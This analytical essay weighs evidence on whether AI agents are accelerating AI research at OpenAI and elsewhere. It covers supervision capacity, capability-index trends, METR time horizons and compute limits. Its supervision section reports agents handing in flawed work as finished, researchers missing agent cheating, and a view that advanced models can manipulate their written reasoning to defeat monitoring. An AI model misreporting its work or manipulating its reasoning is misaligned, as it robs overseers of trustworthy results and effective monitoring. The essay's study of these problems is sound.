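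The interviews cover a few important ideas, so they provide little evidence about the hundreds of lesser decisions in building a model. They may also lag behind the agents' abilities, because researchers must have had many of the ideas in a new model months before its release. The difference between the two models is still interesting because it appeared in only one area of research and within about ten weeks.

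Staff generally thought they were still better than agents at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. iXBT reports that one pretraining researcher agreed but was not at all sure this would remain true for long. Researchers are well placed to notice what agents do badly today, but this doesn't make them good at predicting what the next model will do.

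### How many agents one person can direct

With about eight agent-workdays for each human workday, researchers who did nothing but supervise would have seven and a half minutes for each hour that an agent runs. They must actually have much less, because they also have meetings, planning and their own work.

A simple formula gives the number of agents a person can keep busy. If an agent works alone for $w$ minutes and then needs $a$ minutes of attention, the limit is

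$$N=1+\frac{w}{a}.$$

A person can direct four agents if each works for half an hour and then needs ten minutes of the person's attention. To direct 16 with the same ten minutes each, the person needs agents that can work alone for two and a half hours. Better agents therefore raise the limit by working longer without help and by producing results that are quicker to check. An orchestrator helps by combining several results into one, although a person who reads only the combined version won't see what it leaves out.

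The formula assumes that agents ask for help when they need it. However, OpenAI's researchers describe agents handing in work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. Some complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it in larger experiments. Some safety researchers say they already miss cheating when they direct only a handful of agents.

Suppose an agent hands in ten results a day, one of which contains a serious mistake, and a researcher who studies a result for 20 minutes always finds any mistake in it. Checking one agent's work then takes three hours and 20 minutes a day. With four agents, checking everything would take more than 13 hours, so the researcher might study half of the results and accept the rest unread. On average, two serious mistakes a day would get through, compared with none before. The team would produce four times as many results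 but could no longer trust all of them. People who review agent-written code have the same problem, except that tests catch some of the mistakes.

Agents have reduced some other demands on people's time. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance has declined and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. These declines are better evidence that agents are useful than token counts are, because researchers with a broken experiment have good reason to go back to people if the agents' answers don't work.

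Supervision may become harder even if agents make fewer mistakes. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees less and less value in monitoring a model's written reasoning, because advanced models can manipulate it or complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident people can be in their monitoring. Agents could take over more of the monitoring, but people would then need a way to check those agents.

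### More activity and the pace of progress

OpenAI's researchers are producing more. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to Johnston and colleagues. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. In its November report, OpenAI lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside an index of model capability.

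Only the index measures what the research is meant to achieve. More code may solve more problems or just be longer than necessary. More experiments may test better ideas, or only small variations that nobody would have bothered to try by hand. OpenAI's available computing power also grew, so its researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI itself says these numbers are easy to collect and hard to interpret.

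OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's original has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but its version uses a different set of benchmarks, on which its models score better than on the original set. These figures are consistent with either a modest acceleration or none.

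This doesn't prove that the agents contributed little. Naam points out that the index rises at a constant rate when capabilities grow exponentially. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, keeping up that rate takes more and more work, and agents could be supplying the extra work. To find out, a company would have to compare similar teams with and without agents for several months, which it would be reluctant to do given how much its researchers would give up to keep their agents.

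### Naam's case against rapid acceleration

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) took a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will help to build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. In November he added a comparison between forecasts and the companies' own records. By a common rule of thumb, a gain of five points on the Epoch index doubles the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark. Naam calculates that, for the real tasks agents can complete, this method gives lengths that are 33 times too high at OpenAI and 41 times too high at Google.

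Part of the gap comes from whom METR times. It uses skilled people who are new to a job, and Naam cites estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Accounting for this still leaves a gap of three or four times. Researchers also give agents ambiguous requests, broken tools and occasionally unsolvable problems, although Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for such cases.

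His claim that progress is much slower than forecasters expect depends on the success rate he chose. The logistic curve that METR uses for its time horizons also allows a rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates. If three hours and six hours roughly represent tasks of two to four and four to eight hours (the calculation uses the geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curves through the two rates in each month give these results:

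| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length with 50% success | about 51 minutes | about 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Task length with 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At OpenAI's pace on its index, the rule of thumb would predict nearly fourfold growth over the seven months. Growth on real tasks fell far short of this at 80% success, as Naam says, but came much closer at 50%. The agents seem to have become much better at finishing long tasks some of the time and only slightly better at finishing short ones reliably. Two data points per month are a weak basis for fitting a curve, especially at 80%, which lies outside the range of the data. Still, the 16-minute estimate for October agrees with Naam's adjusted figure.

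Requests that no agent could complete especially affect the 80% figure. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks. Researchers who want to leave agents alone need 80% reliability, but those who can easily discard failures may care more about the 50% figure, which has improved a good deal.

### Whether AI has already sped up AI research

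The strongest outside support for acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data. Naam reports that METR examined the data and estimated that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If "most" means more than half of the extra 90%, AI added more than 45% to the earlier pace.

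Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. METR's finding and the economists' are hard to reconcile if both concern the same acceleration, but METR saw records the economists presumably did not.

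Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, in an April 2026 report listed in *Our latest work*. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which spend more computing power working through a problem before they answer. Progress can therefore speed up because people find a better method, so faster progress alone doesn't establish that AI systems were responsible.

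In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi discusses another possible measure, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any further training. Pachocki has proposed it as a common standard for AI companies. On OpenAI's data, GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Scores began to improve with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

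This coincides with the growing use of agents, but larger training runs or better data could also explain it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may come from how OpenAI made the measurements, and the company acknowledges that it had little text for the test. The measure also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, which accounts for most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

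OpenAI's September report contains indirect evidence that computing power limits how much agents can speed up research. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the number of processors used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total and total use fell by only about 2%.

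OpenAI's researchers thus had experiments waiting for almost all the processors that became free. Agents would therefore help more by choosing better experiments than by proposing more of them. They could also reduce the computing time each experiment needs.
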